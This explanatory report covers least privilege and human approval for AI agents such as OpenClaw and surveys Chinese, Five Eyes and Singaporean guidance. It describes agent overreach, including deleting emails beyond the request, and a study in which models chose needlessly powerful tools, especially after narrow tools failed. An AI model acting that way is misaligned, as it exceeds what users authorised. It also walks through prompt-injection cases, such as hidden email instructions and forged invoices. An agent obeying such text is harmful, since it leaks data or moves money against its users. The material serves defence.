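# Human approval and least privilege as safeguards for AI agents

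## How AI agents act and why their permissions matter

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. A chatbot can answer a question about a file, but an agent can also open the file, change it, email it or delete it. Official guidance on agents, such as the practice guide that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in July 2026, proposes two safeguards. Least privilege means that a program or user holds only the permissions required for its task, and only while they are required. Human approval means that a person allows or refuses a specific action before the software carries it out. Approval is mainly for high-risk actions, meaning those whose harm would be large, hard to reverse or felt by others, such as a deletion, a payment or a disclosure of data.

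Human approval and least privilege are both decades older than language models. Agents make them harder to apply because the program that holds the permissions takes instructions from text, some of which comes from strangers.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through a messaging app such as Telegram, Signal or Discord. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 as Warelay. It was later renamed Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and finally OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It sends text to a separate language model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or a GPT model, and acts on the response.

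OpenClaw spread quickly. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted 117,532 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub) on 30 January 2026, less than ten weeks after the project first appeared there. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) report in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that the count passed 250,000 within four months of release, and that no GitHub project had ever collected more. Stars measure interest rather than use, since people can star a program without installing it. However, Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide because a growing share of the people who install OpenClaw have no technical background. One of its maintainers had warned that anyone who can't use a command line should stay away from it.

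The warning is there because of what the software can do. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists running arbitrary shell commands, reading and writing files, accessing network services and, if the user has connected a messaging channel, sending messages to anyone. The first ability includes most of the others, because a shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system. A program allowed to run any such command can do nearly everything the logged-in user can do, including deleting files, installing software and reading saved passwords. OpenClaw can also load skills from a public marketplace. Skills are add-on packages of instructions or code that give an agent new abilities.

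OpenClaw supports both human approval and sandboxing, but a fresh installation applies neither to shell commands. It runs them on the user's machine without asking for approval, which the maintainers describe as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. The user also has to turn on the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach.

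### One request through the loop

Suppose a user sends an agent the message "Find the invoice the plumber emailed me, save it in my Invoices folder, and tell him I'll pay on Friday." OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes how the software handles such a message, and most other agents work similarly.

1. OpenClaw accepts the message and attaches it to a session, the running conversation with that user.
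2. It assembles the text that the model will read: its own base instructions, descriptions of the installed skills, some standing files from the user's workspace, the conversation so far and the new message.
3. The model reads all this and produces output. Part of the output may be a tool call, a request that the surrounding software perform an action. Here the first tool call would probably be a search of the mailbox for the plumber's name.
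4. The software executes the tool call, or declines to. Just before execution OpenClaw passes the call to any hooks that the operator has installed, which are pieces of code that can alter the call or block it. Once one hook has blocked a call, no later hook can unblock it.
5. The software adds the result, in this case a list of emails, to the conversation and sends the longer text back to the model, which proposes the next tool call.

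The cycle repeats to open the right email, save the attachment and send the reply. When the model produces a final answer with no further tool call, OpenClaw delivers it to the user and stores the record.

Between steps 3 and 4, nothing has happened yet outside the conversation. The model has produced text that describes an action, but ordinary software still has to perform it. A policy check can run at this point, using code outside the model to allow the tool call, block it or send it to a person. Without a check, the software performs the action as the model proposed it.

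The user in this example wrote one sentence, and the agent made at least four tool calls, none of which the user specified. Longer jobs involve many more tool calls per instruction. OpenClaw limits a single run to 48 hours by default, not counting time spent waiting for a person's approval. It also starts on its own at intervals to check for pending work, so some runs begin without any message.

Because of step 5, whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. Here, that text includes both the user's request and the emails, which other people wrote.

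### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave two reasons, neither of which assumes that the program is malicious. The main one was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The other was that when somebody suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to examine.

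Their paper also contains an early version of human approval. In one example, an airline might let a reservation agent make and cancel bookings but not print a list of everyone with a reservation, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, meant to allow human judgement about whether the access is needed.

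Narrow permissions leave one problem unsolved, and its best-known illustration is a story Hardy tells in *The Confused Deputy*, which he calls nearly true. In the 1970s, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

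Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the user who had started it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was relying on for a given write. He therefore called it a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. No access check malfunctioned at Tymshare. Hardy also considered and rejected the obvious patches. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, for example, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added.

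Least privilege would have saved the bills. The compiler needed to write one file and had permission for a whole directory. It would not have saved the statistics file, as Hardy points out, because the compiler really did need to write that one and a user could have named it just as easily. Whatever authority the job requires, the deputy can still misapply. (Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it at the same time. A user with no right to the billing file would then have had nothing to hand over.)

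An agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds its user's authority over mail, files and accounts, and it reads text from anyone who can put it in front of the agent. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, makes this comparison and predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". If anything, an agent is easier to mislead than the compiler, because any sentence it reads might mislead it, while strangers could mislead the compiler only through a file name.

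### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads to make the agent follow them. Suppose the mailbox in the plumber example also holds an email from a stranger, with a hidden instruction to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender. The agent's search returns the email, the software adds it to the conversation, and the model's next tool call forwards the messages. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses a similar email as its example and attributes the attack to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

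A language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data because it receives both in a single sequence of text. A conventional program can receive commands through one channel and data through another, so that nothing that arrives as data ever runs. Labels in the model's input show which part came from the user and which from a web page, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them was learned in training and is not enforced.

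The defences in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* show how weak the separation is between instructions and outside text. OpenClaw wraps outside text in markers that label it as untrusted. It also deletes character strings that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn. Otherwise, a web page could forge a system message. The maintainers acknowledge that this blocks one kind of attack but does not stop outside text from persuading the model in ordinary language.

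Better labels also would not settle whether a sentence is an order or just material, because that depends on what the user wanted, and the sentence itself may not show it. Users reasonably ask agents to follow the set-up steps in a document, for example, and the agent should then act on the document's instructions. OpenClaw's maintainers, though, list a request to read a file and do exactly what it says among their red flags.

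Models have become much better at resisting manipulation. The maintainers cite a crowdsourced contest of 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since had successors. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone may have been higher. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. The maintainers also cite published success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them. They advise operators to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit what the manipulation can achieve.

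In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view by analysing the security of the whole system. They treat prompt injection, malicious skills and tampering with an agent's stored memory as forms of one problem, in which untrusted influence moves step by step into contexts with higher privileges.

### Three sources of harm

Harm from an AI agent can come from an outsider who steers it, a user who misuses it, or the agent's own error or overreach. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between attacks on agents deployed for a benign purpose, accidental harm by those agents, and the use of agents to do damage. Zheng and colleagues also list an agent's own misoperation as a separate risk from prompt injection.

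A tool call that emails a company's customer list to an outside address could have several causes. An outsider may have triggered it through hidden text in a web page. An employee about to join a competitor may have asked for it, in which case the agent correctly followed its instructions. Or the agent may have attached the wrong file when the user asked it to send a client some figures. Overreach is a similar agent error, in which the agent takes a step nobody asked for because it seems to serve the task. For example, an agent may read "organize my mailbox" as permission to delete emails.

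Whether someone is an outsider or a user depends on whether they can message the agent. Everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent that has tools shares the authority its owner gave it, so adding the agent to a group chat makes everyone in the group a user. According to OpenClaw's maintainers, most failures are simple cases in which someone messaged the bot and it did what they asked.

The tool call can be identical in all three cases, so code that examines only the call cannot distinguish them. A permission works the same way in each case. If the agent cannot send mail outside the company, the customer list stays inside. The effect of an approval depends on who gives it. If an outsider has taken control of the agent, or the agent has picked the wrong file, the user has good reason to refuse, provided that the approval request (the message that shows a person the proposed action for them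 to approve or refuse) names the recipient and the attachment. But the departing employee will approve the request, so approval prevents misuse only if somebody else makes the decision.

### Bounds and individual decisions

Permissions limit what an agent can do, and approval decides individual cases within those limits. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the two as layers. When the operator turns the checks on, a shell command runs only if the general policy and a list of permitted commands allow it and, where the settings require it, a person approves it. Once approved, the command can change any file that the underlying permissions let it reach, so those permissions limit the harm a careless approval can do. They also limit the harm from attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injection that achieves little against an agent in a tight sandbox could leak data or alter systems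 if the agent has access to the whole disk and to stored credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right to use an account.

The layers overlap somewhat. OpenClaw's "allow always" button turns a single approval into a standing permission by adding the command to the list of permitted ones, but only for the same arguments in the same folder.

In the plumber example, the agent needs permission to read mail, write to one folder and send mail. It does not need access to the shell or permission to delete anything. Withholding those permissions prevents most of what a stranger could demand by email, but the agent could still forward private messages because it has to be able to send the reply. Similarly, in Hardy's example, the permission needed to write the statistics file could be misused. The user could let the agent send mail only to the plumber, or could ask to approve each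 outgoing message and notice if one is going to an address they have never seen.

Approval would work less well without the narrow permissions. Because the agent can't use the shell, the plumber's customer has only one message to check. With shell access, the customer would also have to judge every command, including many they couldn't read. Attention declines as requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue. Frontier Model Forum raises the possibility that people who click through such requests create only an illusion of oversight.

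## What official guidance asks of people who deploy agents

In the first half of 2026, authorities in China, Singapore and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published advice on running AI agents. Almost all of it includes some version of least privilege and human approval. Its audience and level of detail vary by authority, and very little of it is binding.

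### The TC260 guide

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, is also the country's main standards body for AI safety, as the newsletter AI Safety in China notes. On 31 March 2026, TC260 published a draft practice guide for deploying and using "OpenClaw-type" agents. The public had until 15 April to comment, according to *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation.

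TC260's draft guidance is for individuals and organisations that deploy open-source agents, and it excludes commercial systems. It covers installation, configuration, use and removal, with further measures on cloud security, the supply chain and oversight within organisations. This outline comes from *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026), a summary by the regulatory news service MLex.

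The draft excludes commercial agents, plausibly because they have a supplier whom a regulator can hold responsible for the default settings, while with open-source software that responsibility falls on whoever installs it. The exclusion isn't based on danger, since a commercial agent can hold the same permissions as OpenClaw and make the same mistakes. OpenClaw's defaults conflict with the draft because a fresh installation runs shell commands without asking anyone, so a user who wants to follow TC260's advice has to change the settings first.

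*Agentic AI security risks* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Freshfields, covers the advice in more detail. In its paraphrase of the Chinese text, one recommendation is that individual users limit the agent's permissions to "the minimum scope necessary" and require "manual approval for high-risk actions".

Several of the other recommendations to individuals also limit what the agent can reach. TC260 advises people to run OpenClaw on a system separate from their everyday devices and closed to the public internet, and it explicitly recommends a cloud server with suitable protections. An agent on a rented server can't delete the photos on a laptop. It can still do harm through any account it can log in to, so moving the agent is no substitute for narrowing its permissions. TC260 also recommends encrypting stored credentials. Encryption protects them from someone who copies the disk, but it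 does little against a manipulated agent, because the agent has to be able to use them. The rest of the list is more general:

- install only trusted skills from an approved list, and update through official channels;
- watch for unusual activity, and cap the resources the agent can use up;
- add protections against prompt injection;
- keep sensitive personal data away from the agent where possible.

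According to Freshfields, TC260 gives organisations a different list. It wants them to set up formal governance, give agents least-privilege access, log and review everything the agents do, and train staff on risks such as prompt injection and leaked credentials. They should also keep a central register of approved agents and scan their networks for shadow agents, which are agents that employees have installed without approval. Organisations can identify shadow agents by checking the scan results against the register.

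Trivium China's *TC260 drafts OpenClaw guidelines* (2026) identifies shadow agents as the main news in the draft. They deserve the attention because neither human approval nor least privilege works on an agent that the organisation doesn't know about. The employee who installed it chose its permissions, probably by accepting the defaults, and also answers any approval requests it makes.

Freshfields mentions manual approval only in the advice to individuals. If the draft itself divides the advice this way, the person who approves an action will usually be the person who asked for it, so approval would not stop an employee from taking the customer list to a competitor. The organisation would have to rely on permissions, and on logs that would reveal the leak afterwards.

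TC260 issued the final guide on 1 July 2026, without OpenClaw in the title. USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, translates the new title as "Security Guidelines for the Deployment and Use of Intelligent Agents" in *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. The final guide also covers more stages. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) lists them as assessment, preparation, deployment, use and suspension. An agent should now pass a security assessment before anyone uses it, and its operator should securely erase its data at the end.

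The revision appears to keep least privilege, since MLex reports "strict permission controls" throughout the agent's life. MLex's one-paragraph summary does not mention human approval, but a summary that short is not enough evidence that TC260 removed it.

It is also unclear how far the scope widened. USITO describes the final guide as support for individuals and organisations, while MLex describes it as guidance for companies. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* says it is for organisations that deploy or use agents based on large models. That last description would cover commercial agents as well as OpenClaw. This suggests that TC260 dropped the exclusion along with the name, though none of the three sources reports that change.

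### China's other measures

The TC260 guide is one of about a dozen Chinese documents on agents from 2026. The earliest were warnings to users. On 5 February, according to AI Safety in China, the industry ministry's vulnerability database flagged "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March the national emergency response centre, CNCERT, warned about prompt injection, malicious plugins and agents that misread what their users want. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" ("lobster" is OpenClaw's nickname in China). The manual drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, so it reached people outside the security profession.

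CNCERT followed up on 22 March with a practice guide written with the Cyberspace Security Association of China. Cui (2026) reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that the guide has separate recommendations for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260's draft standards document came nine days later and covered much of the same material.

In April the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body, published a guide that also addresses companies that provide OpenClaw as a service. According to the guide's preface (AIIA, 2026), leading Chinese AI and cloud companies were by then offering one-click installation and managed hosting. The guide sets out three principles: trustworthy operation, controllable permissions and traceable risk. It also includes a checklist for self-inspection. Its main writers included the China Academy of Information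 and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, and Tencent's cloud business.

According to AI Safety in China, the alliance sees cloud providers as the key point of leverage, and it has been collecting good practices and running security tests. The focus on providers seems sensible because many new users have no technical background and will keep whatever settings they are given. A cloud provider can turn on approval for shell commands for all its customers at once, whereas a guide for individuals helps only those who follow it.

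The highest-level document is the policy opinions that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued on 8 May with the state planning agency and the industry ministry. Their title, as given in the Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), shows that the three bodies want to promote agents as well as control them. They define an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, as quoted in Legal Daily's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026). The definition covers both commercial and open-source agents.

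*从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an analysis by lawyers on Mondaq about managing the risks of agents under the new policy, identifies governance principles, minimum safety requirements and a framework for governing agents by category and grade in the opinions. The opinions divide the risks of agents into those inherent in the technology, those from the supply chain and those that arise in use.

An industry guide of 10 June also uses grades. The state news site Xinhuanet produced it with CAICT and others, and 曹 and 向 (2026), in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, described it on the same site. It sorts assistant-type agents into five levels by the strength of their security, from basic compliance at L1 to resistance against advanced, persistent attackers at L5. A buyer can then choose an agent whose level suits the setting. The level belongs to the product, so it doesn't tell the buyer which of the agent's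 actions need approval, though the guide has separate rules on that. (The article also recommends Xinhua's own news archive as a trusted knowledge base for agents, so it is partly an advertisement.)

On 29 July, TC260 opened two more drafts for comment, one on browsers with built-in AI and one on how agents interact. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026), these drafts are for providers of AI browsers, agent services and tools, whereas the March draft addressed the people who run agents.

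### The Five Eyes guidance

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026. The 30-page document is the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agents, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The agencies wrote it for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, so it isn't aimed at private users like the plumber's customer.

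The agencies are more cautious than TC260 about what an agent should do. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that they say organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expanding in steps. If an organisation follows this advice, the agent will propose few high-risk actions, and a person will have few requests to judge.

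On permissions, the agencies warn that "lapses here can change the impact of a buggy agent from minor to catastrophic". This warning concerns faults that occur without an attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from such faults.

The agencies call human oversight an essential prerequisite, along with strong governance, explicit accountability and rigorous monitoring. Oversight is a broader term than approval. A manager who reads an agent's log on Monday is overseeing it, but can't stop the emails it sent on Friday. An organisation could therefore claim to have human oversight even if nobody can refuse an action before the agent takes it.

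### Singapore's framework and its OpenClaw case study

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, before most of the Chinese documents. Freshfields describes four pillars. The first is to assess the risks, which includes choosing suitable uses, limiting the agent's tools and setting boundaries on its operation. The second is to make particular people accountable and to have a person take part in decisions about high-risk or irreversible actions (a "human in the loop"). The third is technical controls, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards. The fourth is end-user responsibility. The organisation should train its users, and they should keep up their own skills so that they don't come to depend on the agent.

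The first two pillars correspond to least privilege and human approval. Their order makes sense because removing a tool from an agent also removes every approval request the tool would have generated.

In May the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, applied the framework to a real product in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). The case study first covers ordinary uses, such as compiling research, drafting emails and coordinating schedules, and then business workflows, such as answering customers' enquiries or pulling data from internal dashboards. Two weeks later, the *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) from CSA Singapore, the country's cybersecurity agency, referred readers to the case study.

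Singapore applied its existing general framework for agents to OpenClaw, while China's TC260 started with guidance for OpenClaw and extended it to agents in general three months later.

### How to limit permissions

All these authorities want agents to have minimal permissions, and the more practical documents suggest how. The most specific advice comes from a research centre under China's industry ministry, as reported in Sing Tao Headline's *OpenClaw｜工信部发布应用风险声明 提出用「龙虾」六大安全建议* (2026), a newspaper article of 13 March on six recommendations for using OpenClaw. The centre advises users to grant only the permissions that the task requires, to avoid administrator accounts when they deploy the agent, and preferably to isolate it in a container or virtual machine. A container separates a program from the others on the same system, and a virtual machine imitates a whole separate computer.

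CNCERT's March guide gives ordinary users similar advice, according to 蕭's report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, *OpenClaw｜國家互聯網應急中心發布使用指南 提供安全防護建議*. It advises them to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container, and to keep it off their everyday office computer. It also advises against running OpenClaw with administrator rights and against storing or processing private data in its environment.

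These measures limit different things. Without administrator rights, an agent can't change the operating system or read other users' files, but it can still delete all the files of the user whose account it runs under. An isolated environment protects those files, except any in folders the user shares with it. Neither measure protects a mailbox that the agent reaches over the internet with the user's password. To limit that access, the user has to give the agent a narrower credential, such as one that can read mail but not delete it, if the mail provider offers one.

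CNCERT's advice to keep private data out is hard to reconcile with what people want from a personal assistant. A mailbox is mostly private data, and an agent without access to it can't find a plumber's invoice. Freshfields' version of the TC260 draft is softer. It recommends limiting the sensitive personal data that users enter or the agent retains.

The Five Eyes agencies also want large organisations to make agents prove their identity continuously while running, with "centralized policy decision points for each action". In other words, a single piece of software under the organisation's control would check every action against policy, so the rules wouldn't depend on how each agent is configured. This suits agents better than permissions an administrator sets once, because the check can take account of the particular action.

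This guidance leaves open how broadly to define a task. The ministry's centre ties permissions to what the task requires, much as Saltzer and Schroeder tied them to "the job". Their programs had fixed jobs, but an agent gets a new one with every message, and a general-purpose assistant might need access to a mailbox in the morning and a bank account in the afternoon. If the task is "be my assistant", the agent needs nearly every permission. A narrower task such as "find the plumber's invoice" requires few, but somebody has to work out the permissions again for the next message.

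### What counts as high risk

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner has also issued a statement on agents, which Freshfields summarises along with the TC260 draft and the Singapore framework. The table compares the wording of these three with that of CNCERT, the industry ministry's research centre and the June guide from Xinhuanet and CAICT.

| Issuer | What needs a person | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
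| Singapore, framework | High-risk or irreversible actions | Takes part in the decision |
| Industry ministry's research centre | Important operations such as deleting files, sending data and changing system settings | Gives a second confirmation or manual approval |
| CNCERT | New agents and high-privilege functions | Approves them as management, after a security assessment |
| TC260, draft | High-risk actions | Approves manually |
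| Hong Kong privacy commissioner | Higher-risk decisions, including the transmission of data | Keeps final control |
| Xinhuanet and CAICT | High-risk operations, including all operations on funds in financial services | Reviews them; for funds, review is mandatory |

"High-risk" leaves readers to decide which actions qualify. Singapore's addition of "irreversible" is more useful, because a user can often tell whether an action can be undone, without having to estimate how likely it is to go wrong. The ministry's centre and the June guide are the most specific, because they name particular actions. The centre's list doesn't mention payments, but it is only a list of examples.

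Rules that name specific actions are easy to apply, but they can cover too much. In the plumber example, the agent's last step is to email the plumber about when to expect payment. The centre's advice requires confirmation for this step because it sends data. A strict reading of the Singapore framework would also call for human involvement, because the email can't be recalled once the plumber has read it. The same rules would apply to every email the agent sends, including a reply to a lunch invitation. A user who finds that excessive has to make exceptions, and the guidance offers little help in choosing them.

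The lists can also cover too little. None of them includes reading, although an agent has to read private messages before it can leak them. Leaving it out is defensible if the user reliably stops leaks when the agent tries to send data, but less so if the agent can send data in ways that don't look like sending, such as opening a web address that contains the data.

CNCERT's rule for companies requires managers to approve a new agent, or a new high-privilege function, before anyone uses it. Unlike the other guidance, it asks people to approve permissions, not specific actions. If managers agree in May that an agent may issue refunds, nobody has to review a refund it issues in August. A company could therefore follow the rule and still have an agent that never asks for approval before it acts.

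### Who decides

Someone has to decide which actions are high-risk and answer the resulting approval requests. The guidance mostly leaves that decision to whoever deploys the agent. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to fit the risks of agents into their existing security model and attitude to risk, so a bank and a bakery could reasonably classify the same action differently. For an individual running OpenClaw at home, the software's settings and any vendor-supplied lists of dangerous commands determine the classification in practice.

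The second job gets even less attention. The ministry's centre treats "second confirmation" and "manual approval" as alternatives, but a second confirmation may be one more click by the person who made the request, whereas approval may come from a colleague with the authority to say no. Only approval by a colleague protects against a dishonest user. Singapore asks for a clear allocation of responsibility, and Freshfields reports that in October 2025 the Australian state of New South Wales had already called for each agent to have a named person accountable for it and defined limits of authority. Naming the person responsible for an agent still doesn't establish whom the agent should ask about a particular payment.

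Chinese lawyers who advise companies on deploying agents see this gap in their own work. In Mondaq's *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点* (on setting approval points for high-risk actions), they write that companies already have the principle that a human should be in the loop but lack the ability to design the point at which the human comes in. They think a usable rule has to specify where in the process the person acts, what exactly they are approving and on what information, how the system carries out the decision, and how the company keeps the record.

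They propose that the department requesting a payment make the first check and the finance department the second, with senior management deciding on payments above a set amount. If no approval arrives, the system should refuse by default. This rule matters for agents that run overnight, when a request may wait for hours, because a system that went ahead after a time limit would treat a sleeping approver's silence as consent.

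The official wording also does not specify how long an approval lasts. If a user clicks OpenClaw's "allow always" button for a command, it is unclear whether later runs of that command count as having "manual approval".

### Legal force

TC260's practice guides are advisory. The preface to TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a January draft of general principles for using AI securely, describes the series as technical documents that spread knowledge of cybersecurity standards and offer guidance on putting them into practice. The security assessments that MLex says the final guide on agents "requires" are therefore binding only on those who choose to follow the guide. The same applies to the "mandatory" review of financial operations in the June industry guide.

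The documents from the other countries have no more force. Freshfields classes both Singapore's framework and the Hong Kong statement as non-binding guidance, and Singapore describes its framework as a "living" document that it will update. The Five Eyes guidance consists of recommendations. The May opinions carry the authority of three central bodies, but the Mondaq article classes them as a policy document.

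China is preparing a stronger measure, a mandatory national standard called "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". The Standardization Administration of China ordered work on it in July 2026 in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice that lists it first among 29 mandatory standards. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with a state standards institute and CNCERT, under the Cyberspace Administration. 宜 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, calls it the world's first mandatory national standard for agent security. The standard is meant to turn general safety principles into requirements that a laboratory can test, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervising agents and controlling their access to the market.

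The planned standard focuses on agent products and services for the public. It largely complements the March draft, which excluded commercial systems and was written for people who run open-source agents themselves. A company that sells access to an agent can expect binding rules. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has no supplier for a regulator to inspect and will probably continue to receive advice rather than binding rules.

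More regulation is likely in China. A new national plan for digital development calls for the country to improve its system for assessing and filing new forms of AI, including agents, Legal Daily reported on 4 December 2026. Filing, which already applies to generative AI in China, means registering a service with the authorities.

Advisory guidance can also gain legal weight through existing laws. According to USITO, TC260 wrote its final guide to accord with China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The lawyers writing for Mondaq warn that after an incident, a company could face penalties or claims for damages for failing to set reasonable limits on an agent's permissions or establish the necessary approvals. Poor records would weaken its position because it might be unable to prove who had authorised what. A regulator or court deciding what was reasonable could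 well consult the official guides, but would not have to treat them as decisive. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* interprets the Five Eyes guidance as a set of best practices that also signals higher expectations from governments.

### Evidence that the controls work

There is good evidence that agents like OpenClaw need controls. Freshfields cites findings that about 12% of the skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace contained malware, and that more than 21,000 installations were exposed to the internet, many of them leaking credentials. In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices. AI Safety in China reports that the agents rarely generated harmful content, but that many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks reliably. That result supports putting controls outside the model, since the model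 can't be relied on to refuse such tasks.

None of these figures measures what happens once the controls are in place. To judge whether approval works, we would need to know how often people refuse the requests they should refuse, and neither Freshfields nor Biometric Update reports this figure from the guidance they summarise. Without experiments, the case for least privilege is stronger than the case for approval, because it follows from how computers work. If an agent has no credential for the bank, and no way to get one, it can't make a payment from the account. Approval depends on a person's judgement in the moment, and we can't work out from first principles how good that judgement will be.

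An article by lawyers on Mondaq describes how human approval might fail. An attacker plants a forged invoice, the company's finance agent recommends urgent payment, and a manager who trusts the agent's explanation approves the transfer. Every control in the guidance has worked as intended, and the log shows a properly authorised payment.

Some of the newer Chinese work could eventually produce better evidence. The June guide sets out methods for grading an agent, including configuration checks, penetration tests (authorised attacks on the system) and tests of security in business use. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that such methods are immature. Until these methods improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency gains.

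## Working out the permissions a task needs

Before an agent can run with only the permissions its task needs, somebody has to turn the task, which may be a single sentence, into settings in a mail system, an accounts package and a bank. They can do it in five steps:

1. Write down the task and what it excludes.
2. List the tools and data it uses.
3. Remove the agent's access to everything else.
4. Narrow each remaining permission by object, operation, amount and time.
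5. Set a time or event at which each permission expires.

The risk assessment in *Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026), a guide from Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, follows a similar order. It starts with the use case, then covers data, connections to other systems and the user's role.

### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle its supplier invoices. The written task might be "Read the invoices that suppliers email to us, enter each one in the accounts as a draft, and pay the suppliers we already use." It is equally important that the agent doesn't take on new suppliers, change anyone's bank details or agree to new contracts.

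Putting these sentences in the agent's prompt is useful but doesn't enforce them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes natural-language prompts as an incomplete security tool, because the user may word them badly and an attacker may override them. The remaining steps turn the description into limits that hold even if the model doesn't follow it.

For this task, the agent has to read mail, look up suppliers, write to the accounts and make payments. It doesn't need a shell, a web browser or the ability to send email, so the company removes all three. A good way to list the permissions a task needs is to do the job by hand once and note every system involved.

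An agent with spare tools may not choose the narrowest one that works. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six of the models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

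The researchers also made the narrow tools return temporary errors, such as dropped connections. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 cases, switched to one after trying a single narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. Instructions in the prompt were of limited help once tools began to fail. Newer models may do better, but withholding the powerful tools prevents any model from switching to them.

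Most of the decisions come in the fourth step, starting with which objects the agent can reach. The company limits the agent's mail access to one folder. If the mail service can only grant access to a whole mailbox, the company can forward invoices to a separate mailbox and connect the agent to that one. The company limits payments to existing suppliers. This limit works only if the agent pays by supplier number and the payment system looks up the bank account in a record the agent can't edit. If the agent could type in the account number, a forged invoice could combine a real supplier's name with a criminal's account.

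The next decision is which operations to allow. Write access covers several operations that a company can often grant separately, such as creating a draft, posting it to the books, changing an old entry and deleting one. The invoice agent only creates drafts, so a bookkeeper sees each entry before it goes into the books. Read access is safer than write access but can still lead to harm, since nobody can reliably undo a disclosure.

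The agent can pay up to $10,000 a day on its own, and a person must approve anything above that. The limit has to apply to the day's total, because with a limit of $10,000 per payment, the agent could pay $30,000 in three parts. The payment system has to keep the running total, because the agent could miscount. The company can also restrict payments to working hours, when somebody is around to notice a mistake.

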